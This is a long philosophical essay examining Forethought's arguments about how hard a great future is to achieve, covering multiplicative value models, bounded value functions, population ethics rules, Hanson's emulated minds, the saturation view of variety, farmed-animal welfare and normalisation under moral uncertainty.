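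*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the essay, asks whether a guaranteed common-sense utopia would be better than a gamble that leads to one of the very best futures one time in ten and to extinction otherwise. Intuitively, the guarantee is much better, which would put common-sense utopia well above 0.1 on the gamble scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this intuition is mistaken, because people who had all they wanted might still have made some of the following choices.

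| What the society does | Why it might lose most of its value |
|---|---|
| Fills the world with blissful beings who have no friends, knowledge or autonomy | Wellbeing may require more than good experiences |
| Spends its resources on rich lives full of striving | If only experience matters, the same resources could have produced far more bliss |
| Treats digital minds as property | Owning a being with moral status may be wrong, even if the being is content |
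| Gives digital minds the vote, and they soon outnumber humans | Human values may have a special importance |
| Makes everybody a copy of one excellent life | Variety may matter |
| Bans some experiences as unnatural | Those experiences may have been the best ones |
| Settles other star systems | Untouched nature may be worth more |
| Leaves other star systems untouched | Flourishing lives may be worth more than barren rock |

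Several of these choices are opposites, and Forethought concludes that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would consider great. Contented inhabitants might not notice that anything was wrong. For example, a society that discounted future welfare by 2% a year would value a life 500 years from now at about 1/20,000 of a present life. It might use up its resources early, and nobody alive would object.

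But because some of the flaws are opposites, they can't all be flaws on a single moral view. Someone who cares only about the quality of experience sees no loss if everybody lives the same excellent life, and doesn't mind if digital minds are property as long as they are happy. The table shows that no future would please everyone, but to show that a future would probably be disappointing on one view, we need to know how many things are essential on that view.

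### The product of five factors

Forethought models a future's value as the product of several factors, which might be happiness, freedom and variety. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and no factor affects another. If one is near zero, so is the product, however high the others are. A footnote in the collected edition of Forethought's *Better Futures* gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021.

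With five factors, the expected value is ½ multiplied by itself five times, or 1/32, which is about 0.03. The upper quartile is 0.034, so three-quarters of futures score less than that. The 99.9th percentile is 0.48, which means that only one future in a thousand scores higher. To check such figures, we can use the chance that the product of N factors exceeds v, which is

1 − v × [1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(N−1)/(N−1)!],

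where L is −ln(v).

Forethought calls the 0.48 future the best feasible one, but elsewhere in the same essay it defines the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 in this model. The choice changes how many futures count as "mostly great", which Forethought defines as having at least half the value of the best feasible future. About 1.6% of futures reach half of 0.48, but only 0.6% reach half of 0.64. Forethought suggests calling a moral view "fussy" if fewer than roughly 1% of futures are mostly great, so the view modelled here counts as fussy by the essay's definition of the best feasible future, but not quite by the figure in its example.

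A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether much of the value might lie in the best 0.01% of futures, beyond the benchmark. In this model it can't, because a perfect future scores 1, only 1.6 times 0.64. If the best futures were thousands of times better than the benchmark, a future could be "mostly great" and still miss nearly all the possible value.

### Objections to the product

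The factors may not be independent. In a footnote to *How to make the future better*, MacAskill considers the extreme case in which all five always have the same value. The expected value then rises from 1/32 to 1/6, although no factor is better on average than before. Something like this could happen if the same institutions made all the important decisions and were either wise or foolish throughout. MacAskill notes the uncomfortable implication that a single decision-maker could be better than many, even one who did slightly worse on each factor. He adds that centralised power has a terrible record and that the argument needs careful handling.

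The factors may also compensate for one another. Forethought supports multiplication with an analogy to a person's life. Someone with good health, friends and money but severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to people for whom everything goes well. That seems right, but it doesn't show that one serious problem removes nearly all the value of a life. Good friends can make up for some bad health. If five independent factors fully made up for each other, we would average them instead of multiplying, and get a very different result.

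| How the factors combine | Value at the 99.99th percentile | Futures worth at least half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Product of five independent factors | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Product of two independent factors | 0.99 | 16% |
| Product of five factors that are always equal | 1.00 | 13% |
| Average of five independent factors | 0.92 | 62% |

The last row uses the same five factors as the first, so the choice between averaging and multiplying changes the share of mostly great futures about a hundredfold.

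Raw multiplication is also a problem in the three-good example, because it gives a value of zero to both the present, which has no shared thought, and one of the futures, which has no craft.

| | Friendship, craft, shared thought (averaged weights) | Sum | Product | Product after adding 1 to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 8, 3.75, 0 | 11.75 | 0 | 43 |
| Future that drops craft | 6, 0, 9 | 15 | 0 | 70 |
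| Future that keeps craft | 6, 3.75, 5.25 | 15 | 118 | 208 |

It is absurd to score the present at zero, because people have lived good lives without shared thought, and a good that no one has ever had can't be essential to a worthwhile life. With the raw product, the weights also have no effect on the ranking, because doubling the weight of a good doubles every score.

Adding 1 to each entry before multiplying removes the zeros and makes the future that keeps craft about three times as good as the one that drops it. Adding 10 instead would make it only 1.1 times as good. Multiplication can therefore favor balance, but somebody has to decide how much a life is worth when one of the goods is missing.

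A product of numbers between 0 and 1 also can't be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing. Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he or MacAskill considered them very unlikely. Letting the factors fall below zero would not solve the problem, because two factors of −0.5 multiply to +0.25, so a second disaster would make the future's value positive.

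Even if the model is right, its implications are unclear. The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to MacAskill and Moorhouse, pointed out that if value depends on many factors, improving one still leaves most of the others wrong. With 100 factors, perfecting one would only double an expected value of about 10⁻³⁰. Shulman thinks there is more to gain in worlds where value isn't so fragile. MacAskill answered that the objection works for 100 factors but perhaps not for five.

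### Putting a ceiling on value

If value has no ceiling and grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, common-sense utopia seems to achieve only a tiny fraction of the value possible. Forethought treats it as confined to our solar system, while the part of the universe humanity could affect has about 10²² stars. Suppose every star could support a society as good as common-sense utopia. A 0.001% chance of filling them all, with extinction otherwise, would then have an expected value of 10¹⁷ utopias. Almost everybody would choose a guaranteed utopia instead, which is one of the main reasons to think that value has a limit.

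A bounded value function has a ceiling, a floor or both, which no outcome can pass. A simple one, with the same shape as the welfare formula for food and string quartets, is

v(x) = x/(h + x),

where x is an amount of good and h is the amount that takes us halfway to a ceiling of 1. If h is one star's worth of common-sense utopia, one utopia is worth 0.5. The 0.001% gamble is then worth about 0.00001, and the guaranteed utopia wins easily.

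A ceiling on total value changes the size of the gaps between guaranteed outcomes but keeps their ranking, so a future that contains more good than another still scores higher. The new gaps change which gambles are worth taking and how close a modest future comes to the best one.

If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, it makes almost no practical difference, because there is probably so much life elsewhere that humanity's contribution falls on a nearly straight part of the curve. For example, if h is 1 and the rest of the universe is worth a million units, adding two units raises the total score by almost exactly twice as much as adding one. Tarsney and Thomas prove related results, showing that many ways of valuing populations behave like addition when enough other lives exist.

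To make common-sense utopia look good, the ceiling must apply to the difference humanity makes, but this can favor a policy that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and h is 1. A steady policy adds 5 in either case, so the universe ends up at 5 or 15. An uneven policy adds 15.1 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4.9 if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up at 15.1 or 5.1. The uneven policy therefore gives the universe slightly more value at the same odds. But capping the difference gives the steady policy an average of 0.83 and the uneven one only 0.05.

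MacAskill has since worked with Christian Tarsney on another kind of ceiling, which he presents in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). It limits the value of each kind of experience, which makes variety valuable. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares the view to a map of all possible experiences, where each life lights up its own region and further lives of the same kind add less and less light.

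### Goods and bads, together or apart

Most large futures will contain some bad things, and a bounded function can account for them in two ways. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads (b) from the goods (g), then applies the function to the result, giving v(g − b). Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and the bads separately, then combines the results. If bads count symmetrically with goods, this gives v(g) − v(b).

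Forethought compares a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad.

| | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 9 | 5 |
| Joint aggregation, h = 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Separate aggregation, h = 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Separate aggregation, h = 20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Joint aggregation ranks the two futures as addition does. Separate aggregation reverses the ranking when h is 1, because the second five goods add only 0.08 near the ceiling while the first bad costs 0.5. With a positive balance and a symmetrical curve of this shape, separate aggregation always gives a mixed future a lower score than joint aggregation does. (Forethought has the inequality right in a footnote but back to front in the main text.)

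But a lower score doesn't always change the ranking. When h is 20, neither future is near the ceiling, so the extra goods still add more value than the bad takes away. With this formula, the ranking flips when h is exactly 5. How much a small amount of bad matters under separate aggregation therefore depends on how quickly goods approach their ceiling.

### One part in 10²²

For futures that spread across the stars, the effect is enormous. Forethought's argument has four steps.

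1. Common-sense utopia fits around one star and is at least halfway to the ceiling, so v(1) is at least 0.5.
2. If bads count symmetrically, one star's worth of bads costs at least 0.5.
3. If a civilisation fills 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of it is bad, it contains one star's worth of bads.
4. Its goods are worth less than the ceiling of 1, so its total value is less than 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

The same share of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. The more highly someone values common-sense utopia, the fewer bads the view tolerates. If one utopia is worth 0.8, a single star's worth of bads subtracts 0.8, leaving the whole civilisation worth less than 0.2. A larger h would make the view more tolerant of bads, but it would also reduce the value of common-sense utopia. If h were a million stars' worth, one utopia would be worth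 about a millionth of the ceiling.

A mostly great future needs a near-total absence of bads only if the benchmark, the best feasible future, is itself nearly free of them. When h is 1 and a civilisation fills nearly all the stars, its value is very close to 1/(1 + b), where b is the number of stars' worth of bads. A civilisation of that size is unlikely to have no bads, so perhaps even the 99.99th-percentile future would contain a million stars' worth. The best feasible future would then be worth only about a millionth of the ceiling, and any such civilisation with fewer than about two million stars' worth of bads would be mostly great. How narrow a target that is would depend on how much the amount of bad varies between futures.

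Separate aggregation also requires a choice about what to count as a single good or bad. OscarD, a commenter replying to MacAskill and Moorhouse, found it hard to say whether the method should apply to moments, whole lives or galaxies. Suppose the little suffering in common-sense utopia amounts to a billionth of the good, and we count every painful moment as a bad. One utopia is still worth 0.5, but 10²² copies would contain 10¹³ stars' worth of bads, and their total value would be about 10⁻¹³. Copying a wonderful society would make things far worse. If we instead subtract each person's pains from the pleasures of their own life before adding up, and every life comes out well worth living, there are no bads and the copies are worth almost 1. I would need a strong reason to accept a method whose results depend so heavily on this choice.

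A floor on the value of bads also causes problems. When h is 1, a world with 99 units of bad and no good scores −0.99. Adding a million more bads lowers the score by less than 0.01, while adding one good raises it by 0.5, so under separate aggregation, doing both makes the world better. Forethought considers this totally wrong and thinks the badness of a future may have no limit. But if goods have a ceiling of 1 and each star's worth of bads subtracts a full point, a civilisation with more than one star's worth of bads is worse than extinction, however much good it contains.

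### How joint aggregation tips

Joint aggregation tolerates bads much better, since a future can contain a great many of them and still score close to the ceiling if the goods far outweigh them. But the score is too sensitive to small changes when goods and bads nearly balance. A future might contain a million galaxies of bads, a million galaxies of goods that exactly offset them, and one common-sense utopia around one more star. Its net value is one utopia, so it scores 0.5 if h is 1. Without that last star, it scores 0, the same as extinction. If 20 billion galaxies contain 10²² stars, the two million galaxies contain about 10¹⁸, so a change of one part in 10¹⁸ moves the future from worthless to mostly great.

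Simple addition also puts the line between good and bad futures where gains and losses exactly balance. But under simple addition, a future just above that line is barely better than nothing, whereas under joint aggregation with a low ceiling, it is half as good as the best future. Forethought calls this problem scale tipping.

OscarD suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star then no longer changes the verdict, because it hardly changes the average of 10¹⁸. MacAskill agreed and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version of this view. But he objected that it gives up separability, still needs a cap on the difference humanity makes, and would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation.

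Joint aggregation has a similar problem with extinction if there is no limit to how much bads can lower a future's value. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of the worst future is then enough to cancel out the value of the best, even if the best is otherwise certain.

### What makes the target narrow

Forethought concludes that on most plausible moral views, great futures are a narrow target if nobody tries harder than people do today to find out what is best and bring it about. People who did try harder would be more likely to achieve a great future, so the conclusion doesn't imply that such a future is unlikely.

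The product model yields a narrow target only if a single moral view has several essential factors that are largely independent and can't make up for one another. Forethought's list of possible flaws makes it plausible that there are many ways to go wrong, but it gives much less support for the other conditions. The separate-aggregation argument depends instead on a low upper limit to the value of goods, a way of counting under which nearly every large future contains some bads, and a best feasible future with almost no bads.

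For views that put no ceiling on value, the conclusion depends on cosmic scale and on how much better the best use of resources is than a typical one. If the best use of a star were worth 100 times as much as a typical use, a civilisation would need to put almost half its stars to the best use to reach half of the possible value. Forethought expects differences of this kind because wealth, city sizes and the success of creative works vary enormously, and experiences seem to as well. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have "sacrificed all the rest of life for a few hours" of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is some evidence that the best experiences stand out, but it compares moments in human lives, so it is little evidence of how much value other minds could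 get from a star.

The main way to keep the target wide is to combine a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes with joint aggregation. Forethought rejects this combination largely because it leads to scale tipping and ranks the steady policy above the uneven one. But separate aggregation can imply that 10²² copies of a wonderful society are far worse than one, which is at least as hard to believe as those results. Someone who finds scale tipping easier to accept has a coherent reason to think that common-sense utopia would achieve most of what we could hope for.

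## How the number of lives changes the verdict

So far, the present and the future in the three-good example have had the same number of people. Suppose instead that the future without craft has more. By present weights, each life there is worth 12 points, compared with 14 in the present, so if we add up the lives, the future is better once its population is 17% larger. Even someone who gave shared thought no value, and scored each future life at 6, would have to prefer the future if it had two and a half times as many people. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, and with growth on that scale, the disputes about weights hardly matter.

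This result depends on adding up lives, which is only one of the rules in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main rules, and three are enough to show how they disagree.

### Three ways to count lives

Suppose a population has n people, all with the same wellbeing w. A life with w = 0 is neither worth living nor worse than no life at all.

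- On the total view, the population's value is n × w.
- On the average view, its value is w, however many people there are.
- On a critical-level view, its value is n × (w − c). A life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level c, and a life below that level subtracts value.

| | 10 billion lives worth 14 each | 10 trillion lives worth 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 140 billion | 200 billion |
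| Average view | 14 | 0.02 |
| Critical-level view, c = 1 | 130 billion | −9.8 trillion |

On the total view, the second population is better, though its members' lives are barely worth living. But a critical level just above 0.006 is enough to reverse this ranking, because it subtracts that amount from the total for each of the second population's ten trillion members. The ranking also reverses if the zero, the point at which a life becomes worth living, has been set about 0.006 too low, and it is hard to imagine anyone locating that point so precisely.

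The average view also has odd implications. If another 10 billion people with lives worth 13 joined the first population, the average would fall to 13.5. On this view, their existence would make things worse even if it harmed nobody. Parfit (2004) adds in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that, on the same view, it might be best if only the best-off nation, such as the Norwegians, had children from now on.

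Critical levels lead to a worse result, because they can rank torment above lives worth living. With c at 1, 10 billion people in torment, with lives worth −900 each, would score about −9 trillion, which is higher than the score for the 10 trillion people whose lives are slightly worth living. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) says he cannot see how such a view could be true. A milder version counts lives between zero and the critical level as neither good nor bad, but then it makes no difference whether people in that range have fairly good lives or barely tolerable ones.

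Greaves reports that every known rule for ranking populations faces serious objections, and traces this to proofs that no ranking can satisfy every condition in certain sets, even though each condition seems compelling by itself. Anyone who chooses a rule must therefore reject at least one condition that seems compelling.

### Losing the best things in life

The total view implies that however good the lives of 10 billion people are, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In his illustration, the people in the larger population have only muzak and potatoes. They never suffer, but hardly anything in their lives is good.

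He thought this was hard to accept both because each life is poor and because most of the good things in life have disappeared from the world. To separate the two reasons, he imagined a version in which the best things survive but are spread so thinly that each person enjoys one of them once, with muzak and potatoes the rest of the time. He found this version less repugnant. So part of the worry is about losing the best things, and that part remains however many people enjoy the lesser ones.

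That led Parfit to a view he called perfectionism, on which losing one of the best things in life can make a change bad even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. He imagined the world losing Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. Perfectionists have to object early in this series, because by the time the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, it would be silly to refuse large benefits to the worst-off people in order to save it. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him.

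Thirty years after the essay first appeared, Parfit defended a more careful version. Each life worth living adds some value, and the combined value of such lives has no upper limit, but enough high-quality lives are better than any number of much poorer ones. No ordinary value function can represent this. If each poorer life added the same amount, their total would eventually exceed any value we assigned to the excellent lives. Parfit concluded that we shouldn't represent value by numbers here, which would rule out most of the calculations in the three-good example.

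### The spectrum argument

The main argument against ranking some goods above any amount of others goes from the best goods to the worst in small steps. It starts with many people at a wellbeing of 100. A much larger population at 99 seems better, an even larger one at 98 seems better than that, and so on down to 1. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

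Parfit's version imagines people who stop developing at 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to newborn babies. If a large enough increase in numbers always makes up for losing one more year of development, a vast number of contented babies who never grow up is better than a world of flourishing adults. A longer series goes back through our ancestors to animals with pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun.

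He replied that neighbouring populations in such a series are only imprecisely comparable, much like the options Chang calls "on a par", so the larger one is not better. Comparing each population with the next therefore doesn't establish how the first and last populations compare.

He also faced a harder argument, which starts with a group at a wellbeing level of 100. The first change raises them all to 101 and adds a million times as many people at 95, which is surely an improvement. The second puts everybody at 99. The original group loses 2 points each and the others gain 4, so the total gains are two million times the total losses. To avoid the first step down the spectrum, Parfit had to deny that the second change makes things better. He conceded that the denial isn't plausible in itself, but found it easier to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. According to *Imprecise lexical superiority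 and the slightly less repugnant conclusion* (2018), his view implies a nearly identical conclusion anyway.

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues without appealing to imprecision that the spectrum argument is invalid. Its premise is that a large enough increase in the number of lives can make up for *some* small loss of wellbeing. But the losses may have to get smaller at each step, so the series may never reach the bottom of the spectrum.

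Ng's levelling-off rule shows how this can happen. Suppose we multiply average wellbeing by n/(10 + n), where n is the number of people in billions.

| People | Wellbeing of each | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 14 | 7.0 |
| 20 billion | 12 | 8.0 |
| 50 billion | 10 | 8.3 |
| 200 billion | 9 | 8.6 |

Each population is better than the one above it, and the series could continue forever. But no population with a wellbeing of 7 or less can be better than the first, however large it is, and that includes the 10 trillion people at 0.02.

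A defender of the spectrum argument can insist that the steps have a fixed size, say half a point. In this example, no number of people at 8.5 would be as good as 200 billion at 9, which may seem strange. Broome thinks we can't trust intuition here. Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that for every population, there is some loss small enough for extra people to make up for. The second is that one size of loss is small enough for every population. Only the second claim leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

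He is right about the logic, but Parfit's harder argument supports one-point steps directly. The levelling-off rule avoids that argument only by rejecting the part that seemed beyond dispute. For example, if 10 trillion people are at 100, the rule implies that raising them all to 101 and adding a million times as many people at 95 makes the world worse, because the average falls to about 95.

### Trillions of emulated minds

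Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives the most detailed picture of a future with enormous numbers of people and low incomes. An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Companies copy a small number of very productive people until trillions of ems compete for work and wages fall close to the cost of keeping an em running. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but they become rich.

In his chapter *Choices*, Hanson says that whether this would be good or bad depends on the judge's criteria. He is fairly positive himself. The book's website says that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em", and in a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, he points out that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. If the ems' lives are worth living and they exist in addition to the humans, they are a huge gain on the total view.

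A subsistence wage doesn't imply a life barely worth living. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book of the same name, judges most ems comfortable, and a commenter there guesses that they typically live about 10% above subsistence. The ems' share of all wellbeing depends heavily on how good their lives are. If 10 billion humans have lives worth 14 each, 10 trillion ems would provide 59% of all wellbeing if their lives were worth 0.02 each, and 99.7% if they were worth 5 each.

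If the ems aren't conscious, they provide none of it. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, also writing for Econlib, thinks that letting ems eclipse biological humans makes sense only if ems are literally conscious. He thinks the scenario is very bright for biological humans, but estimates that they are the subject of about 2% of Hanson's book. *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes the worst case as an advanced civilisation "with nobody there to benefit".

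Other criticisms concern what the ems would be like. Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. According to Hanson's *Age of Em Criticism*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the scenario little moral value even though he thinks it is full of happy, complex creatures. Alexander fears that competition would later remove mind-wandering, breaks and socialising. The ems would then lose the best things in life, as in the world of muzak and potatoes, though their world would be busier.

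Caplan asked Hanson to rate three worlds from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the present Earth, the age of em, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson began his reply at Econlib by stressing that he had written the book as an expert on facts, not values. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but nobody can rate these worlds without making value judgments.

Ems also make it hard to say what counts as one life. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson suggests that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small loss. On a critical-level view, it matters whether such a copy is a separate person. If c is 1, one life worth 14 scores 13, but the same experiences divided among 20 short-lived copies, each worth 0.7, score −6. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley treats this dependence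 on where one life ends and another begins as a reason to prefer the total view, on which both versions score 14.

### One galaxy out of 20 billion

The largest populations in this debate would live far beyond Earth. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, ideal societies in all of them would be worth 20 billion times as much as an ideal society in one. An ideal society confined to the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use.

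On such a view, quality within one galaxy can hardly make up for a lack of scale. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with lives, but achieved only 1% as much value in each, would be worth 200 million times as much as the superb one in the Milky Way. But the smaller civilisation's low score doesn't make it bad. Forethought notes that around the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This would have cut the score of any fixed future by the same factor, even though the lives in it stayed the same.

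### Copies and variety

If one kind of life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources, the total view implies that we should copy it as often as resources allow. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives, and hardly any of those lives are alike. Homogeneity has the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill prefers Variety, but two popular principles together imply that Homogeneity is better.

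1. Raise everybody in Variety to the level of its best-off person, leaving their lives just as different as before. Some people gain and nobody loses, so the world gets better.
2. The improved world now has the same number of people at the same level as Homogeneity. If only levels of wellbeing matter, the two are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than the original Variety.

MacAskill rejects the second step because he thinks it also matters how different the lives are. His toy model has nine kinds of experience on a three-by-three grid, with barely good and barely bad ones in the centre. An experience of any other kind divides its wellbeing equally between its own cell and the neighbouring ones, and a cell that receives x points of wellbeing is worth x/(x + 1).

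Suppose a world has 60 points of wellbeing. If they all come from copies of one experience in the middle of a side of the grid, six cells get 10 points each and the world is worth about 5.5. If they come equally from the eight outer kinds of experience, the world is worth about 7.7. Extra copies of the one experience can't close this gap, because together they can never be worth more than 6.

The full version has vastly more kinds, and copies lose value only when there are enormous numbers of them. MacAskill, replying to comments on the Forethought draft, says that two blissful clones are "a lot better than one". He also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that lives barely worth living can cover only a small part of the grid. He acknowledges that he chose such features partly because they produce the verdicts he wants.

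His best argument for variety concerns a single life. Given an extremely long life, most people would rather have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the best one endlessly, even if they could never get bored. But a person who chose variety would live through all of those experiences, whereas each person in Homogeneity lives only one life, so nobody experiences the repetition.

*The Reified Referent*, a reply to MacAskill, develops this objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal, and each person is exactly as well off as in the first. MacAskill's view ranks the first world higher, although neither person would care which world they were in. The post concedes that nobody experiences a sum of wellbeing either, but replies that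 a sum at least counts only things that people feel. One commenter turned the objection around, arguing that exact copies can't be told apart from the inside, so it is also unclear who benefits when somebody adds another.

Part of the appeal of Variety may come from its practical benefits. A reader of the Forethought newsletter suspects people prefer it because a world of clones would be boring to live in. The Cosmos Institute argues that variety is valuable because people discover what makes a life good by trying different ways of living. Both explanations are plausible for societies we know, but neither applies to MacAskill's comparison, in which the copies are as well off as anyone in Variety. Anyone who still prefers Variety must think variety matters for its own sake.

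### Human progress and farmed animals

We can try these rules on a past change. Most people think the world has improved enormously since industrialisation. Suppose that the billion people alive in 1800 had lives worth 2 each, and that the 8 billion alive now have lives worth 10 each. The total has then risen from 2 billion to 80 billion, a gain of 78 billion.

That calculation leaves out farmed animals. Farms now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Most are chickens that live only a few weeks, so the number alive at any moment is smaller, about 30 billion. Neither figure includes fish. To compare the animals with the people alive today, we should use the 30 billion, since a few weeks of misery are not as bad as a year of it.

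Suppose a farmed animal's life is as bad as a modern human life is good, but we multiply its wellbeing by a weight r because its feelings may be less intense than ours. The animals then subtract 300 billion × r. If we ignore the animals that already lived on farms in 1800, this cancels the whole human gain when r is 0.26. Someone who sees no value in there being 7 billion more people would count only the 8 points by which each person's life has improved. The human gain is then 64 billion, and the animals cancel it when r is about 0.21.

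Reasonable ways of setting r give values on both sides of these thresholds. Someone who goes by the number of neurons would give a chicken roughly 1/400 of a human's weight, and the animals would then subtract less than a billion. Someone who goes by how animals react to injury, fear and confinement might choose a weight of 1/3, and the animals would then subtract 100 billion. How bad the lives are matters just as much. If they were worth −2 before weighting instead of −10, the animals' losses couldn't cancel the human gain even with a weight of 1.

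Parfit's views count against avoiding the problem by ranking music, science and friendship above any amount of animal suffering. He was willing to rank such goods above any number of lesser pleasures, but he rejected the view that preventing great suffering always matters less than preserving the best things in life. He also denied that suffering matters less when there is more of it. If MacAskill's view treated good and bad experiences alike, the suffering of very similar animals would eventually count for less and less. Forethought's draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and MacAskill considers the difficulty of handling very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. In his preferred version, the effect becomes large only at astronomical numbers, so the animals on today's farms would still count almost in full.

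People who disagree about r can still agree that the verdict would be safer if farmed animals' lives were made no worse than not existing. Those lives would then take nothing away from the human gain, however much weight the animals were given.

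## Choosing when unsure which method is right

Even after careful thought, someone may be unsure which method of weighing a future to trust. In the three-good example, they might think it equally likely that losses count the same as gains and that losses count 2.25 times as much. An obvious response is to score the future by each method and average the results.

With the averaged weights, moving to the future that drops craft gains 9 points and loses 5.75, so simple weighing scores the change at +3.25. To score it on the conservative view, we could multiply the losses by 2.25, which gives −3.94, or divide the gains by 2.25, which gives −1.75. These scores express the same view in different units, and on that view alone they always lead to the same choice. But when we average the conservative score with the simple one, whether the change counts as an improvement depends on the units, because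 the average is −0.34 if we multiply the losses and +0.75 if we divide the gains.

The gamble method doesn't help, because it leaves each view's zero and unit open, just as it does for the scores of different selves. The zero is harmless, because moving it adds the same amount to every option. The unit matters, because multiplying all of a view's scores by ten gives the view ten times as much influence on the average. The average value of an option is

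p₁k₁V₁ + p₂k₂V₂ + … + pₙkₙVₙ,

where Vᵢ is the option's value on view i, pᵢ is the person's credence (degree of belief) in that view, and kᵢ converts the view's units into shared ones. Nothing in the views' own rankings tells us what the k's should be.

Some philosophers conclude that we can never, or almost never, compare the size of a gain on one moral view with its size on another. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that people make such comparisons all the time. For instance, most of us understand the claim that killing animals is much worse if they have rights like ours than if they don't. This shows that some comparisons make sense, but it doesn't provide a method for the harder ones.

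### A cautious option and an ambitious one

Forethought works through an example with three moral views. Value has no limits on the first view, both a ceiling and a floor on the second, and only a ceiling on the third. On the second and third views, the ceiling applies to the total after subtracting bads from goods.

The cautious option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, which we treat as the worst feasible future.

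| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The ambitious option is better than the cautious one on the unlimited view but worse on the other two. If someone has equal credence in all three views and averages the scores without rescaling them, the cautious option gets about 0.53 and the ambitious one −332.7.

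Almost all of the difference comes from one number, the −10,000. Even if the person's credence in the ceiling-only view were 0.02%, with the rest split equally between the other two views, the cautious option would still score higher.

### Four shared scales

Averaging the scores as they stand assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. The next table shows the averages under other assumptions. Extinction is zero in every row, and the averages can only be compared within a row.

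| What the views have in common | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Variance, if all four outcomes are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, if dystopia has a 1% chance and the others 33% each | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise judgements | 167 | 1,667 |

The extinction-to-best scale is simple, and it uses two outcomes that matter on almost any view. Forethought rejects it because it depends on the size of the universe. When astronomers found that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the unlimited view's score on this scale for any future of a fixed size fell by the same factor. The discovery would have left that view with almost no influence on choices between options of a known size. It would be absurd to disregard a view that values larger futures because the universe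 turned out to be larger.

The worst-to-best scale has the same flaw, but it seems to treat the views more fairly. Ted Lockhart, who proposed a version of it, compared it to an election in which every vote counts equally, however strongly the voters feel. It applies the zero-one rule to moral views instead of people. In the example, it divides the ceiling-only scores by 10,001 and the others by 2, so the dystopia no longer outweighs everything else and the ambitious option wins.

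However, this scale ignores everything between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a view that forbids all lying. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. On the worst-to-best scale, a lie is as bad on the strict view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth, even if her credence in the strict view were only 0.000001%.

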